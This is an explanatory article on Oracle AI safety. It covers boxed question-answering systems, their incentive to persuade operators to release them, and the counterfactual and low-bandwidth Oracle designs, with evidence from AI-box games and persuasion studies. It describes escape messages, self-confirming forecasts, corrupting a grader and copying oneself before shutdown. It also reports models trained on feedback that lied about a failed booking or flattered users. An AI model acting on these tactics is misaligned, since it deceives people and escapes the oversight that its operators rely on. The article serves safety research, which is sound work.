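# Oracle designs that avoid manipulating their users into releasing them while still giving helpful answers

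## Why an AI that only answers questions might persuade people to release it

In research on AI safety, an Oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. Its operators ask the questions and could also release it, for instance by connecting it to the internet. The idea appeals to researchers who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans and doubt that anyone will know by then how to give such systems safe goals. An Oracle could still forecast an epidemic or pick the most promising of a hundred research projects, and humans would decide what to do with the advice.

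An Oracle's answers lead people to do things they would not otherwise have done, which might include releasing it. Earlier work on Oracles had left this problem open. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs, the counterfactual Oracle and the low-bandwidth Oracle, meant to remove any gain from manipulating the reader while still rewarding useful answers.

### The case for Oracles, and the limits of the box

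The main argument for building an Oracle rather than a freely acting AI is that its builders have less to specify. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagined libertarians, communists, religious groups and many others each building an autonomous AI that they considered safe. Each group would have to write most of its own values into its AI, so the AIs would differ. If the same groups set out to build a safe Oracle, they would all aim for a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong judged the safe Oracle much easier to build because this goal takes much less description than a set of values.

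The box physically confines the AI to a shielded room, with no manipulators and a single channel for text. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a longer paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, covers such controls in more detail. A good box closes every way out except the people who talk to the system. Armstrong counted that as a real achievement, but he held that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe "merely because it is boxed". In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, including Armstrong, called the approach "only moderately promising" and expected it to work for a short period at best.

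Armstrong's 2013 paper describes what a rule forbidding an Oracle to escape would have to contain. The rule would have to define the Oracle as the physical machine, any exact or slightly altered copy of its code, any other program that behaves in much the same way, and any collection of smaller programs that together do what the Oracle would do. It would need an equally firm definition of time, because a system free to redefine its own chronology could redefine much else. These definitions would have to be rigorous enough for a machine to apply, and a gap in any of them would let the system escape. Armstrong thought that people already understood physical confinement fairly well and expected the main improvements to come from work on the system's motivation. Armstrong and O'Rourke took that approach with the counterfactual Oracle. They left the system free to write a dangerous answer and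 tried to arrange its rewards so that it would have no reason to.

### One question, one bad answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke stated the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it a higher numerical score, called its reward. Their model is about the smallest possible Markov decision process. Such a process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for which state and reward follow from each action.

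An operator asks a question, which puts the Oracle in a starting state. The Oracle then chooses one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. If it chooses any of o₁ to oₙ, the process moves to an end state and the Oracle receives the reward for that answer. If it chooses e, the answer eventually leads to its release, and it receives the highest reward available. An episode runs from the question to the reward.

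By construction, the reward R(e) is greater than R(oᵢ) for every i, so a system that maximises reward picks e. Improving the other answers doesn't change this, since even a perfect answer scores less than escape. A more secure box doesn't change it either, because it blocks actions such as sending a signal through the power supply but leaves e among the possible outputs. Blocking all outputs would make the Oracle safe, but it could no longer answer questions.

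Escape here means any way an output leads to the system gaining more control than answering questions allows. In the model, escape earns the highest reward because a system with that much control could presumably get itself a high score regardless of the quality of its answers.

The model assumes that e always works. Real attempts at manipulation can fail, but manipulation can still be the Oracle's better option even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that escape is worth V to the Oracle, an honest answer is worth r, and a manipulative answer succeeds with probability p and is worth nothing if it fails. Manipulation then has the higher expected value whenever pV is greater than r. If escape is worth a hundred times as much as an honest answer, any chance of success above one per cent is enough. A manipulative answer might also be a fairly good answer, in which case the Oracle loses little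 if the attempt fails, and the threshold is even lower.

### What an answer can do

The symbol e includes cases where an answer persuades an operator to release the AI and cases where an answer changes the world in a way that later frees the AI. An answer can also make itself come true, which is a separate problem. A precaution against one of these may not help with the others.

Persuasion works only if an operator reads the answer and chooses to release the Oracle. The risk therefore depends on who the operator is, how many people must agree to the release, and what rules they must follow.

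The consequences of an Oracle's answers can undermine its confinement without anyone deciding to release it. In one case from Armstrong's 2013 paper, people build a technology to the Oracle's design without detecting a flaw hidden in it. In another, a society comes to depend on its Oracle so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off. A gatekeeper who would refuse any request to release the Oracle offers no protection in these cases, because nobody makes such a request.

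Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study how well a sceptical person can cope with advice from a cleverer source that may be hostile. A player would receive advice from a program far stronger than the player. The program would be chosen at random to be either friendly or trained to make the player lose, and the player would know only the odds. The experiment would measure how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before listening is worthwhile. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40 per cent worse news for real Oracles than one of 20 per cent.

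An answer can also make itself come true. If an Oracle predicts that a share will rise and investors believe it, they bid up the price and the forecast turns out right. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore does best by giving whichever forecast it can most reliably bring about. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's words, it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". This problem is easy to overlook because it can arise without superintelligence or any interest in release, as long as the Oracle is scored on accuracy and its audience acts on its forecasts.

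### Assuming the worst

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that e exists rather than deriving it, and called the assumption deliberately pessimistic. They reasoned that nobody knows how powerful AI systems will become or when, how easily answers can sway people, or what precautions operators will take, so they treated the Oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and supposed that at least one available output would free it. A design that is safe against such a system is also safe against all weaker ones, so nobody has to measure a particular system's ability to manipulate people before using it, or measure it again when a better version arrives.

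Because the model assumes that Oracles will persuade people to release them, it cannot serve as evidence that they will. The assumption may also lead designers to accept heavy restrictions on systems that could not have manipulated anyone. The model is pessimistic about the Oracle's ability, but it assumes that the box is perfect and that the Oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down, which trained systems may not do.

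How much all this matters depends on how far-fetched e is. There is some evidence on that, nearly all of it about persuasion.

### The AI-box games

The oldest evidence comes from a role-playing game. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought a boxed AI could never talk them into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay if he failed. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Yudkowsky afterwards set out rules, which he said he had followed on his own side in both games. Any release must be knowing and voluntary, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and neither side may ever reveal more than the outcome.

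Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. In a later post, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more games for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the other two before he stopped playing, which brought his total to three releases in five games. Other people also played the game, and one described the result in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Another player, Tuxedage, claimed two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, although Tuxedage was the gatekeeper in one of the two games listed there.

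These games are weak evidence. Five are too few to support a rate, one man played the AI in all of them, and people are more likely to write up surprising results. Because of the secrecy rule, outsiders cannot check why a gatekeeper gave in, and a gatekeeper might have had private reasons, such as wanting others to take the danger seriously. Losing $10 is also very different from releasing a real machine. The rules favour the AI in some respects, since the gatekeeper has to keep talking and decides alone, whereas a laboratory could use a committee and end the conversation at will. But a human played the AI, so Yudkowsky's two defeats do little to show that a more capable system would fail. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, the games show that some people who feel certain they would refuse are wrong.

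### Experiments on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives far better evidence of how persuasive current AI systems are. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a partner who tried to raise that rating, and then rated the proposal again. The partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

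Across the first two studies, the AI models moved opinion by 13.9 points relative to the control group. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Pooling the first three studies, the AI models beat the online workers by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6 and the debaters by 4.6. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, but they still finished 4.1 points behind. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders reached the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

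The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 per cent.

These results may not fully carry over to an Oracle and its operators. The participants were paid volunteers with no particular reason to be on guard, and they were deciding only about an opinion or at most a pound. An operator would know they were talking to an AI and would have instructions to distrust it. Moving an average rating by 14 points is also very different from getting someone to abandon a firm commitment. The effects faded, too. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three studies five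 to ten months later, the AI effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading is less reassuring when the decision is whether to release an Oracle, because an operator who is persuaded only briefly may be unable to undo the release.

The team also found that participants were very poor at noticing falsehood. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up, so an Oracle operator's feeling that an answer is honest may be a poor guide. More encouragingly, AI models became less persuasive when the researchers held them to the human debaters' message length and writing speed, about 55 words every minute and a half. The models lost their lead over the coached debaters, but they were still about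 as persuasive as these very well-prepared humans.

The researchers had instructed these models to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats whether a system would manipulate people without such an instruction as a separate question. Its experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India measure how well manipulation works (efficacy) separately from how much a model engages in it (propensity). The escape model depends on both, because it requires an answer that works and a reward that leads the system to choose it.

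### Manipulation learned from feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Admitting the error tended to bring a bad rating, and after training the model would claim that the booking had gone through. Models that had shown almost no harmful behaviour of this sort began to show it within a few rounds of training.

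The team then made most of the simulated users sensible and left only 2 per cent who would reward harmful answers. The model learned to identify those few from what it knew about them and behaved well with everyone else. The change barely showed up in standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data as a remedy helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Another remedy, having a second model veto harmful conversations, worked in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

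The conversations in these settings lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model was not following a long plan. A short horizon does not prevent manipulation if the user reacts within it. The evidence is limited because Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose settings where they expected trouble, though they argued that a small minority of real people plausibly do give similar feedback.

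Later work found smaller effects in the same direction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Of the five kinds of bad behaviour they tracked, four became more frequent in both models. The fifth, disinformation on social media, rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent of posts in one model and fell in the other. Some of the percentage increases look striking because the starting rates were low. For example, misleading sales pitches increased by 14 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches.

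In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic towards real users, flattering and agreeing with them regardless of the merits. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much weight on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and named this as one of several changes that may have contributed. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company added that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a bias in people's preference ratings passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

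These studies support the narrower claim that the escape model needs, which is that when a system's reward depends on how readers react, training can find answers that influence readers to react in the rewarded way. Nobody in these cases rewarded a system for getting itself released, and none of the studies reports a system trying to do so.

### Switching the Oracle off first

If the danger comes from what happens after someone reads the answer, the designers could end the episode before anyone reads it. The Oracle writes its answer, and the machine shuts down before an operator opens the file. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered this arrangement and accepted that it removes the incentive to manipulate. A later release has no value to a system whose rewards have already stopped, so V is zero in the earlier notation.

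Unfortunately, r has fallen to zero too. Rewarding a true answer above a false one requires comparing the answer with the world, which usually takes time. A forecast of a share price three months from now can't be scored until the three months are over. If the episode ends at once, a careful forecast and a string of random letters earn the same reward, so the Oracle has no reason to prefer the forecast. It has no reason to avoid e either, so safety depends on how unlikely a system with no preference between its outputs is to produce the dangerous one.

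Keeping the episode open until the answer is scored restores the Oracle's incentive to answer correctly. But if operators read the answer in the meantime, anything they do in response, including releasing the Oracle, can affect the score. A useful design has to reward correct answers without letting the Oracle gain from what readers do with them. The counterfactual Oracle attempts this by scoring only answers that nobody reads. The low-bandwidth Oracle lets people read every answer but restricts the Oracle to a list of answers from which its designers have tried to exclude e.

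## The counterfactual Oracle: rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

In a short forum post, *An Oracle standard trick* (2015), Armstrong advised designers to run an Oracle's output through a random process that makes the Oracle act as if nobody will read its message, since such a system has no reason to manipulate its readers. One commenter worried that an incorrect belief about its own situation would make the Oracle less accurate elsewhere. Armstrong replied that the trick involves no false belief, because it changes only what the Oracle values. Similarly, a gambler whose wins and losses count double when a coin lands heads will accept the same bets as someone who thinks heads has a two-in-three chance, while knowing that the coin is fair. Armstrong's trick goes further and gives no weight to the cases in which somebody reads the message.

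A year later Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, shared a draft called *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. One of its designs was a "Counterfactually Unread Agent". His paper with O'Rourke developed this into the counterfactual Oracle, which turns the trick into a procedure that operators could in principle carry out. arXiv lists that paper under the draft's title, but the document itself is headed *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

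### How one episode runs

1. The operators ask about some quantity F that will later have a definite value, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The Oracle writes its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure takes place. The operators choose the probability of erasure, ε, in advance and keep it small.
4. If there is no erasure, which is the usual case, the Oracle receives a reward of zero and the machine shuts it down. Only then do the operators read o.
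5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automated grader stores it, waits until a source chosen beforehand reports the value of F, and sets the reward according to how close o came. The episode then ends.

The Oracle must not be able to predict or influence the draw. If it knew that no erasure was coming, it would also know that every answer would earn zero, so it would have no reason to answer carefully. If it could influence the draw and the scoring formula always gave negative scores, for example, the Oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

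The need to grade answers also limits what the operators can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a question about whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the grader learns the result. If the operators would drop the treatment whenever the answer was erased, the grader would have nothing to compare the answer with.

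### Rewarding an honest number

The grader needs a formula that scores a forecast against the outcome, and an obvious formula can reward the forecaster for reporting the wrong number. Suppose a share has a 60 per cent chance of ending up worth nothing and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 10, so its expected value is 4. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty is 4.8 for a forecast of 4 but only 4 for a forecast of 0, so the forecaster does better by reporting 0.

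A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a function S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when o equals E(F), the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard recipe for building one. Take any smooth function g whose graph curves upward everywhere, write g′ for its slope, and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

To see that this works, suppose that the forecast has no effect on F and write μ for E(F). The expected score is then g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o). Differentiating with respect to o gives

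g′(o) − g′(o) + (μ − o)g″(o) = (μ − o)g″(o).

Because g curves upward, g″(o) is positive. The expected score therefore rises with o until o reaches μ and then falls, so the best forecast is o = μ.

With g(o) = o², the rule becomes 2Fo − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². This differs from the squared-error score, −(F − o)², only by the term F². A forecaster with no influence over F cannot change that term, so the same forecast maximises both expected scores. In the share example, a forecast of 4 has an expected squared error of 24, compared with 25 for a forecast of 5 and 40 for a forecast of 0.

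### Why the Oracle forecasts an unread world

The counterfactual Oracle's reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where E stands for the erasure and I_E equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Episodes without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

ε · E[S(F, o) | E],

where the bar means "given that". The factor ε is positive and does not depend on the answer. A small ε lowers the stakes but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, and the Oracle maximises its reward by maximising its expected score given an erasure:

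g(o) + (E(F | E, o) − o)g′(o).

The proof's only assumption about the world is that o cannot affect the outcome after an erasure, because nobody reads it. E(F | E, o) therefore equals E(F | E) whatever the Oracle writes. Replacing μ with E(F | E) in the earlier derivation gives the best answer, o = E(F | E). The Oracle thus reports what it expects F to be if nobody ever sees its forecast.

It is easy to see what goes wrong if the assumption fails. Let m(o) be the expected outcome after an erasure when the Oracle writes o. The derivative of the expected score is then

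(m(o) − o)g″(o) + m′(o)g′(o).

The extra term, m′(o)g′(o), is what the Oracle gains by moving the outcome. Hiding the answer is meant to guarantee that m′(o) is zero, which makes the term disappear.

The Oracle also no longer has an incentive to output the escape message e. If people read it, the Oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. If an erasure hides it, the message can't persuade anyone, and the grader scores it as a bad forecast.

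Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion graphically in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A causal influence diagram represents a system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world as nodes, with arrows for causal influence. The researchers proved that a system can have an incentive to control part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward, once links that give the system no useful information are removed. In the diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people act on what they read, and another runs from the world to the reward, because the outcome determines the score. The system therefore has both an incentive to influence the world and a means of doing so.

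In a counterfactual Oracle, the two arrows are never both present. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so there is no arrow from the world to the reward. When an erasure hides the answer, there is no arrow from the answer to the world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, combined both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but only the counterfactual world, where nobody reads the answer, affects the reward. They expected this kind of solution to help with incentive problems in many other settings.

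### Several questions at once

The design puts no limit on the length of an answer, and one erasure can cover many questions. If the operators ask about F₁ to Fₘ together, the reward is

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)).

After an erasure nobody reads any of the answers, so the Oracle maximises the sum by making each forecast as good as it can. All the answers have to share one draw, because with separate draws the operators might read o₂ while o₁ stayed hidden, and their reaction to o₂ could change F₁. The Oracle would then have a reason to choose an o₂ that made F₁ easier to predict.

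The operators can also ask which value a variable X is most likely to take and how likely that value is. The Oracle returns a value x and a probability o, and the grader scores o as a forecast that X will turn out to be x. The reward is I_E · S(I_{X=x}, o), where I_{X=x} equals 1 if X is x and 0 otherwise. For this question, Armstrong and O'Rourke require g to be increasing as well as upward-curving.

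Suppose three firms are bidding for a contract and, if nobody sees a forecast, their chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With g(o) = o², naming the favourite and reporting 0.5 earns an expected score of 0.25. Naming the firm with a 30 per cent chance and reporting 0.3 earns 0.09, and naming the outsider and reporting 0.2 earns 0.04. Exaggerating the favourite's chance by reporting 0.9 lowers the expected score from 0.25 to 0.09.

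The squared-error score would fail here. With honest probabilities, naming the favourite scores −0.25, the middle firm −0.21 and the outsider −0.16, so the Oracle would score highest of the three by naming the outsider. It could score higher still by naming a firm that had not bid and reporting a probability of zero. The term F² no longer drops out of the comparison, because F now depends on which firm the Oracle names.

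### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 to 0. If people see the forecast, investors and consumers respond to it, and the company makes 70 per cent of that base profit plus 60 per cent of the profit the Oracle predicted. The Oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, produced a profit forecast, and learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased.

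As training went on, the network's mean squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in episodes where the public saw the forecast. This happened because the network had learned to predict profits in a world where nobody saw its forecasts.

The remaining error arises because a company's profit changes when people read the forecast. For example, company 20 has a base profit of 6, and the trained Oracle forecasts 6. When people read this forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, which is 30 per cent more. The percentage is the same for every company that makes a profit. If the operators ask about each company equally often, the squared error on published forecasts should therefore settle at about 19.

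A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An Oracle graded by squared error on its published forecasts would score best by giving this self-confirming forecast. The Oracle's record would look perfect, and its forecast would have pushed the company's profit 75 per cent above the base figure.

The scoring rule 2Fo − o² would do even worse with published forecasts. Substituting the profit rule for company 20 gives a score of 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as o increases, so the Oracle would predict the largest profit it could write down. The two scores have the same best forecast only when the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

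This simulation shows that the definition behaves as the mathematics predicts. It provides little evidence about safety, because the network had no way to learn manipulation. The network could output only a number, and it never received feedback on a forecast that people had seen.

### Asking again after an erasure

After an erasure, the operators have no answer and may be tempted to start a second Oracle and ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first Oracle expects them to ask again, it will forecast a world in which its own answer disappears and people read the second Oracle's answer.

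The profit rule for company 20 shows how quickly this undoes the design. An Oracle that expects no repeat forecasts 6. If it expects the operators to ask once more after an erasure and receive the answer 6, it forecasts the resulting profit, 7.8. If it expects up to two repeats, it forecasts 8.88. (These figures ignore the small chance of a further erasure.) If the operators keep asking until they receive an answer, the only consistent forecast is 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that the erasures were meant to prevent. A similar problem can arise when another organisation asks its own Oracle the same question.

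In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the paper, a reader suggested making the Oracle assume that people would ignore all its future answers as well, so that the operators could repeat their questions freely. Armstrong replied that the answers would then describe a world in which n erasures had happened in a row. This has probability εⁿ and would probably make the operator act very frustrated. If ε is 1 per cent and the operators ask three questions, the probability is one in a million, and there is little reason to care about a share price in such an unlikely world. Armstrong preferred making erasures rarer to allowing repeat questions.

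### The price in data

Making erasures rarer slows down learning, because the Oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, it takes about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 graded answers. Raising the rate to 10 per cent reduces this to about 10,000 questions, but the operators then lose one answer in ten and are not allowed to ask for it again. Feedback on forecasts is also delayed, since a forecast for three months ahead takes three months to grade, even if many others are being graded in parallel.

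The derivation leaves out this drawback because it applies to an Oracle that already maximises expected reward, and any positive ε is enough for such an Oracle. A system that has to learn needs examples. Operators could train it first on historical records, whose outcomes no forecast can change, and then use erasures to keep it up to date, which brings the design close to ordinary supervised learning.

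The zero reward after a published answer can also slow training, though it has no effect on an ideal reward-maximiser. A learner that cannot tell whether an erasure took place would get zero reward for good and bad answers alike 99 times in 100, so it might take a very long time to learn which answers earn reward. Skipping the learning step after published answers avoids this problem and gives the Oracle no new incentive.

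### A forecast that leaves out its own readers

Even a fully trained counterfactual Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so this premise is false from the start. The answer "describes the wrong world" if the outcome depends on what they come to believe.

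How much this matters depends on the question. A forecast of tomorrow's rain stays just as accurate after people read it. A forecast of how an epidemic would spread if nobody received a warning is wrong once people respond, but it may be exactly what a health ministry needs to decide whether to respond. A share price forecast that assumes nobody reads it is less useful to an investor who wants to know next month's actual price, particularly if many others are reading it too. If publication always shifts the outcome in the same way, as it does for the 26 companies, operators can notice the pattern and privately correct for it, but announcing the corrected figure would shift the outcome again.

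A commenter on *An Oracle standard trick* raised a harder case. The more people rely on an Oracle, the stranger the world becomes when it gives no answer. If companies and traders normally base decisions on its predictions, a forecast that assumes its silence will describe the resulting confusion. The commenter imagined a military Oracle predicting what a country's enemies would do while the country's defences were in chaos from losing the Oracle. Lowering ε does not help, since a rarer erasure is likely to be a bigger shock. Putting many questions under one erasure makes the problem worse because the operators lose all the answers at once. The design therefore suits an Oracle that people consult occasionally better than one that a whole economy depends on.

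Heitzig prefers an answer that remains true after people read it, but there may be several such answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Announcing either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would make that forecast come true. Whichever number the system picks, it is making a decision about the founder's future, and a system with hidden preferences could exploit that freedom. Heitzig would therefore have the system report a set of values chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is the range from the forecast that assumes people receive no information to the self-confirming value reached by repeatedly updating that forecast. For company 20, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

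This range accounts for how readers react to it, but it is much less precise than a single figure. Heitzig also notes that proper scoring rules have difficulty eliciting set-valued forecasts, so operators could not simply ask a counterfactual Oracle for a range and grade it the same way. The counterfactual Oracle avoids choosing among self-confirming predictions, of which there may be many, because E(F | E) is a single number. This approach seems better for questions where publishing the answer makes little difference to the outcome.

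*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adapts the idea for a predictor that is meant to have no goals. Users would ask it how likely an event is, assuming, for example, that the machine deletes the answer immediately. The paper warns that if the assumed scenario contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. The counterfactual Oracle has some protection against this because its answers really are erased from time to time, and it receives a score when they are, so it has evidence about what happens then.

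### Escape messages by chance

The reward gives the Oracle no reason to write an escape message, but it can still write one. Early in training, it has not yet learned which answers earn a reward, so it may try them more or less at random. Because erasures are rare, people read almost everything it writes during this period.

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the operators would read about 99,000 answers by the time the grader had scored 1,000. If one random answer in a billion would lead to the Oracle's release, the chance that the operators would read such an answer is about one in 10,000. If one in 100,000 would, the chance is about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportion, though it is presumably tiny for strings of random characters, and a bare number between 0 and 25 leaves hardly any room for persuasion. A system that already writes fluent prose starts out much closer to writing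 a persuasive message.

Operators can avoid most of this risk by setting ε to 1 at the beginning, so that nobody reads any answers until the system forecasts well. Some risk remains if the grader scores only part of the answer. For example, if the Oracle writes an explanation followed by a number and the grader looks only at the number, every explanation earns the same reward, including any that would manipulate the reader. Operators can prevent this by asking for the number alone, but then they lose the explanation.

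### The grader and the off switch

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a secure grader in their safety argument, and say that their conclusion holds "as long as the automated validation system is not vulnerable to manipulation". After an erasure, only the grader receives the answer, and it determines the Oracle's entire reward. The design removes the incentive to manipulate people, but an answer that corrupted the grader into recording a perfect match could earn more reward than any honest forecast. The operators would have trouble noticing, because the rules forbid them to look at erased answers. A grader that the Oracle cannot corrupt would also be very hard to build if the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, as the model assumes.

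One reply is to make the grader too simple to attack. It could record the outcome before it receives the answer, then only calculate the distance between the two numbers. The answer could not change the recorded outcome, and a number of limited length would give the Oracle very little room to manipulate the grader. This seems convincing for share prices, if the Oracle cannot tamper with the source of the data. It is less convincing for answers in ordinary language, because a grader that can interpret an argument may also be manipulated by it.

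Software can also fail in ways that its designers did not foresee. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game made the game run arbitrary code, which could in principle let a player rewrite its own score. A causal diagram of the game would omit this influence unless its author already knew about the flaw. Trained systems often exploit flaws in their scoring, so an unnoticed weakness in the grader would be dangerous.

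The design also assumes that the shutdown works. An Oracle needs time to work out its answer, and a sufficiently capable one might use that time to copy itself to another machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude this by assuming a perfect box, so their design deals only with what the Oracle can achieve through its answers. A system that values only the reward for the current question would usually gain nothing from a copy that outlives the episode, but one that also values later rewards would gain from it, and shutting down the original would not remove that motive.

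A reader of *Oracle paper* described how a system with such long-term aims could defeat the design without leaving the box. It would answer every question with an escape message. However often erasures occurred, somebody would eventually read one of the messages, and the system would then get the highest possible reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic. The episode ends before anyone reads the message, so an Oracle that maximises this reward has no interest in the long term. When the reader asked why that assumption was reasonable, Armstrong answered that the designers give the Oracle its reward function and so can, in theory, confine it to a single episode. But confining the reward to one episode does not by itself ensure that a trained system will care only about that episode.

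## The low-bandwidth Oracle: answers chosen from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design removes the escape message e from the outputs the Oracle can choose, but leaves the Oracle's incentive to escape in place. The operators lose no answers to erasures and can ask about the actual world. The design's safety depends on which outputs are on the list.

### From yes and no to a list

In the simplest version, the operators ask one question and the Oracle can answer only yes or no. A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the Oracle. More generally, the designers write a list L of answers, satisfy themselves that none could lead to an escape, and let the Oracle choose one. L might contain the companies on a stock exchange or the applications a funder is considering.

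Designers who want a wider range of answers from the Oracle can set a length limit instead. They estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow every message shorter than that. A person can check a list of 32 company names in a minute, but a limit of five letters allows about 12 million strings, which is too many to check, so the designers have to rely on their estimate.

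"Bandwidth" here means how much information the Oracle can send, measured in bits. A choice between two answers carries one bit. Each further bit doubles the number of possible answers, so a choice from 32 answers carries five bits and a choice from 1,024 carries ten.

Armstrong had already suggested this kind of limit in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He thought an Oracle restricted to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would need considerably longer to manipulate its operators. Letting it report a probability to three significant figures gives it hundreds of possible answers, which increases the risk, though the operators might need fewer follow-up questions. He also acknowledged that, even through a narrow channel, an Oracle could still use the content of its answers to push human development in a particular direction.

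### Who decides that an answer is safe

The designers have to vet the list before the Oracle gives its first answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not explain how to estimate K, and the evidence on persuasion helps little. Even the shortened messages in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were about 55 words long and came one after another in a conversation, so the experiments don't show how long an answer, between a single word and a paragraph, has to be before it becomes dangerous.

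K also depends on how capable the Oracle is and who reads its answers. A limit that is safe for one system may be too high for its successor, so someone has to judge how well each new system can manipulate people. The counterfactual Oracle was meant to make that judgement unnecessary. A yes/no Oracle mostly avoids the problem, since even an arbitrarily intelligent system can't do much to persuade people with one bit.

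An answer's effect depends on the question, so reading the answers alone is not enough. "Yes" is harmless if the question is whether it will rain, but dangerous if the question is whether the operators should connect the Oracle to the internet. An answer can also cause harm when people act on it. The name of a drug candidate can't persuade anyone of anything, but a company that manufactures the drug may discover years later that it was poisonous.

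A comment on *Contest*, a July 2019 forum post by Armstrong, describes a more extreme case. Suppose the list contains several courses of action, one of which would stop a dangerous AI from arising. If that AI would give the Oracle the highest possible reward after taking over, the Oracle gets the most reward by recommending a different action. To remove the options that let the AI take over, the designers would need to know what each option would lead to, which is close to what they wanted the Oracle to tell them.

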